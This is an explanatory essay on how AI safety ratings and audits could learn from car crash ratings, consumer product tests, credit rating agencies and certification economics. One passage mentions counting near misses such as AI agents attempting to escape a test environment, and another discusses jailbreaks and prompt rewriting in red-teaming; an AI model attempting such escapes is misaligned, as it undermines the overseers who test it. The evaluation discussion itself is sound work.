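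The benefit looked much smaller for the "small overlap" test, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found a 12% lower risk of death, but this was across all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify the small overlap ones. An earlier IIHS study had found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of serious frontal crashes. If the whole benefit came from that quarter, the risk of death in those crashes would be lower by 0.12 ÷ 0.25, or nearly half. A rating can look weak simply because the outcome data include many events it wasn't meant to predict.

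### What the outcome would be for AI

To check an AI rating in the same way, evaluators need an outcome that people can observe later. For a rating of how carefully coding agents handle files, that outcome could be the number of files they wrongly delete per million tasks, and for a rating of a company's security, it could be confirmed break-ins.

Public incident reports are a poor source for incident rates. Suppose agent A's customers report half of their incidents to newspapers and databases, and agent B's report one in 20. If the public record shows 20 incidents for A over a million tasks and 60 for B over ten million, A appears more dangerous, with 20 reported incidents per million tasks to B's six, although the true rates are 40 for A and 120 for B. Crash researchers have fewer such problems, because police record serious crashes whatever the make of car, and each car has an identification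 number that shows its model. AI incident reports often omit the model's version, and the public seldom knows how many tasks the model has done.

Large customers could supply better data. Suppose one agent wrongly deletes files in one task per 10,000 and another does so in two per 10,000. A company that ran about 240,000 tasks with each agent would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one with thousands of programmers could run that many within a few months. Insurers could learn something similar from claims.

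Ratings of companies are harder to check because there are so few companies. Suppose a rater ranks nine developers, and thieves later steal model weights from two of the bottom four. A random ranking would do as well one time in six, so this result is only weak evidence that the rater is skilled. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no outcomes to check ratings against. Evaluators could instead count near misses, such as failed attempts by agents to escape a test environment. But a company that looks harder for near misses will find more of them, so the most careful company could end up with the worst record.

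### Repeatable tests and hidden questions

A rater without a long record can publish its methods so that others can repeat the work. IIHS publishes the procedure for its small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with a quarter of its width making contact and a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat. A rival laboratory can check the result, but carmakers can also design for the test. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating.

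Drivers of the other six were still better protected, because a stronger car body helps in real crashes too. But a language model that has memorised the answers to published questions may be no better at answering new ones. AI evaluators therefore keep questions secret, which makes it harder for others to check their results.

As a compromise, AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that Google's double-blind pilot used, has a practice set of prompts that developers can work with and a hidden set reserved for grading (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Specialised AI models mark the replies, and people check a small share of the marks. The tested system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Each test is a single request and reply, so a grade of Excellent is not evidence about long conversations.

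Outsiders can examine the published standard and the practice prompts, but they have to trust MLCommons about the hidden prompts. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped develop the benchmark, so, as with FrontierMath, readers also need to know who can see the hidden prompts.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with exceptions. It suggests that evaluators who hide questions should describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples. It also warns that holding back a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. Evaluators can share working jailbreaks privately with the developer or a government institute.

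An evaluator can make a hidden test easier to trust in other ways:

- Before testing, publish a checksum of the file of questions. When the evaluator retires the questions and releases them, anyone can confirm that nobody changed the file after seeing the results.
- Let a second evaluator with no connection to the first run the hidden questions and publish its own scores.
- Record every change to the test and its effect on the scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends this for evaluators who adjust prompts or marking rules as they go.

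### Euro NCAP's first results

On February 4, 1997, Euro NCAP published its first ratings, which scored seven small cars out of a maximum of four stars. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Manufacturers already had to pass legal crash tests, but nobody published the results, so European buyers had no way to compare the safety of two cars before these ratings.

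A few months earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that the industry wanted the results to be fair and objective (UK Parliament, *New Car Assessment Programme*). Once the results were out, manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass and that no car could get four stars (The AA, *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). The programme had a good answer to the charge of unfairness, since it had based its tests on procedures that a European safety committee had developed for legislation (Hobbs and McDonough, *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)*).

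Five months later, the Volvo S40 became the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars, according to Euro NCAP (1997). This disproved other manufacturers' claim that no car could get four stars. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that Rover withdrew the 100 from sale because the results had put off so many buyers. Renault was disappointed with three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. In 2001, a new Laguna became the first car to get five stars.

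Harsh ratings don't prove that a rater is accurate, since harshness also attracts attention, but Euro NCAP took a real risk by publishing them. Its backers included the British and Swedish governments, and Britain alone had spent more than £1 million on the programme by the end of November 1996. A rater that depended on carmakers' fees would have found it much harder to give a popular car one star.

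The European Commission notes that some carmakers began to advertise their stars, but that carmakers responded very poorly to the separate scores for protecting pedestrians. When it wrote, fewer than 7% of the cars tested had reached three stars in that category. Buyers care more about their own safety than about the safety of people they might hit. Ratings of AI products could have the same weakness, because customers will probably look more at scores for reliability than at scores for harm to strangers.

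### The infant car seat retraction

In January 2007, Consumer Reports published tests of 12 infant car seats and said that most had failed, some disastrously. It had tried to reproduce a side impact at about 38 mph, but the American road safety regulator concluded from the data that the conditions matched a crash at more than 70 mph. When the regulator tested the seats at the intended severity, they stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article two weeks after publication.

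Someone could double the speed by mistake. In the government's side-impact test, a moving barrier hits a stationary car. If the two weigh about the same and move off together, the car gains half the barrier's speed, so a 38 mph strike accelerates it to only 19 mph. A laboratory that accelerates the child seat to the full 38 mph is reproducing a strike at about 76 mph, which has four times the energy of a 38 mph strike.

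An outside laboratory had run the tests. Consumer Reports had two independent experts investigate, and it attributed the error to misjudgements and a misunderstanding with the laboratory. The error could have done serious harm if it had led parents to stop using their seats. But the regulator found the error within days because it could get the data and repeat the test. Consumer Reports also withdrew the whole article instead of defending the parts that might have been valid.

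AI evaluators can make similar mistakes. A broken harness or a wrong answer key can make a good model look bad, so a surprising result is a good reason to check the test setup before publishing. Evaluators can also commit in advance to announcing corrections as prominently as the original finding. Readers can't conclude much from the fact that a rater has never published a correction, since it may be very careful or may never have looked for errors.

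### Bose v. Consumers Union

Companies can sue a critic over a bad review. In 1970, Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through Bose 901 loudspeakers "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer who had listened to it must have known this. The judge awarded Bose about $115,000.

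An appeals court reversed the decision, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. The courts had treated Bose as a public figure, so it had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The engineer's poor description of the sound was not enough to prove this. The Supreme Court also told appeal judges to examine the evidence of malice for themselves. It did not decide whether the actual malice rule applies to every criticism of a product.

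The ruling gives American evaluators considerable protection for honest mistakes, but Consumers Union had to defend one phrase for 14 years. The group later had a harder case over the Suzuki Samurai. It had rated the car "not acceptable" in 1988 because it tipped up in a turning test. Suzuki argued that the testers had changed the course after the car got through the original one. In 2002, an appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the case, and the two sides settled in 2004 without payment.

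An AI evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt until the model misbehaves could face the same accusation. Repeated rewriting is a legitimate way to show that a failure is possible, provided the report gives the number of attempts. Evaluators can reduce the legal risk by keeping complete records, describing what they observed as literally as possible, and separating those observations from their opinions. Other countries may give critics less protection, and a company can sue over a breach of its terms of service even if the report is entirely true.

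### Official recognition as a licence

In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator, let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It didn't define the term, but it accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the term too. The SEC later recognised a few more agencies, but mergers had left only the original three by the start of 2003.

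Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that these rules had turned a good grade into a regulatory licence, which let a bank hold less capital or a fund buy a bond that it otherwise couldn't. Issuers would pay the agencies for this licence even if the grade gave investors no new information. This would explain how the agencies prospered even though their ratings lagged behind the news. Two years later, all three rated Enron a safe investment until four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

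Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested the idea using the SEC's 2003 recognition of a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. DBRS had already rated many American companies, so recognition added no information about them. Yet their bond yields then moved in the direction implied by the DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one step better than those of the other agencies cut a company's borrowing cost by about 0.39 percentage points. Investors evidently accepted lower yields because regulators now recognised the ratings.

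Ratings may still be informative. Bond yields responded to Moody's first ratings in 1909, before any regulator used them, and the default tables show that corporate grades rank borrowers well, though not whether investors would have known as much from bond prices. Partnoy's argument is also consistent with accurate ratings, since the licence only removes the need for accuracy. An agency with a good record on corporate bonds could therefore still sell A grades on structured securities that went on to default 27% of the time.

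AI auditors may soon be in a similar position, because the White House accord and Illinois's law create demand for audits. A company that only needs to comply has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest audit that meets the requirement. Some form of accreditation is still useful, because without it anyone can call themselves an auditor. To keep accreditation from becoming a mere licence, a government can publish its criteria, admit several auditors, recheck some of their work and publish the results for each auditor. It can also avoid giving a company legal protection just for passing an audit. In 2010, Congress told American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but by then many private contracts and investment policies relied on them too.

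### Why a single certifier may reveal little

Accrediting only one auditor would create another problem, because a monopoly certifier can earn the most by testing products thoroughly and revealing almost nothing. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999).

Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and only the seller of each product knows its value. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish. If it charges a fee of *P* and publishes each product's exact value, only sellers whose products are worth more than 2*P* will pay, by the same calculation that showed which companies gain from disclosing their security. The certifier earns the most by charging $25, which half the sellers pay, for an average of $12.50 across all products.

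Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether a product has a certificate, and certifies every product whose seller pays. If buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless, every seller needs a certificate. Certified products then sell for their average value, $50, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. It earns four times as much while giving buyers no information. If some products were so dangerous that they had negative value to buyers, the certifier would reject those and give all the others the same certificate.

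The result depends on strong assumptions. The certifier has no competitors, tests perfectly at no cost, charges everyone the same fee and always follows its announced rule. Buyers draw the right conclusions and have no other way to learn a product's quality before they buy. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Real certifiers may care about their reputations, and a simple pass can be useful if it refers to a detailed public standard, as UL's mark does. Still, the model gives a good reason to accredit more than one AI auditor and to require them to publish findings as well as a verdict.

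### Rules for publishing an AI rating

ISED recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, its method, the system and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. For a report that a company may dispute, an evaluator needs to include the following:

- **The claim.** State what the test could have shown to be false. "Safe" is too vague, but "gives no instructions for self-harm when a child asks" can be tested.
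- **Access.** List what the evaluator could see and do, and any requests that the developer refused.
- **Date and version.** Give the dates of testing, the exact version name and the settings. If the evaluator couldn't confirm which model answered, say so.
- **Uncertainty.** Give the number of independent trials and a range. A score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, in ISED's example.
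- **Funding.** Include credits, free access and shares as well as fees.
- **The developer's reply.** Send the developer the factual findings with a deadline, print its reply, and list any changes made because of it. A change to a score needs new evidence.
- **What was not tested.** Put this near the main finding, where people who read only the summary will see it.

Suppose a parents' association tests an invented homework app and announces: "Independent audit proves that HomeworkPal is safe for children." A sound version would be:

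> From November 2 to 6, 2026, testers sent HomeworkPal 4.2 600 different requests for methods of self-harm, written in English in the style of 11- to 14-year-olds. They used ordinary free accounts with default settings. Two people read every reply, and none contained a method. If real requests resemble these and the app treats other users the same way, it gives a method in fewer than about one in 200 such cases (95% confidence). The testers did not try long conversations, images, other languages or deliberate attempts to get round the filters, and could not confirm which model produced the replies. The parents' association paid for the work, and the company provided neither money nor special access. The company says it changed its filters on November 12, and nobody has tested the new ones.

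The limit of one in 200 comes from the 3/*n* rule. Some parents will find that rate worryingly high, and the original announcement gave them no way to know that the test couldn't rule it out. A newspaper with room for only one sentence can still print an accurate one: "HomeworkPal gave no self-harm methods in 600 test requests."
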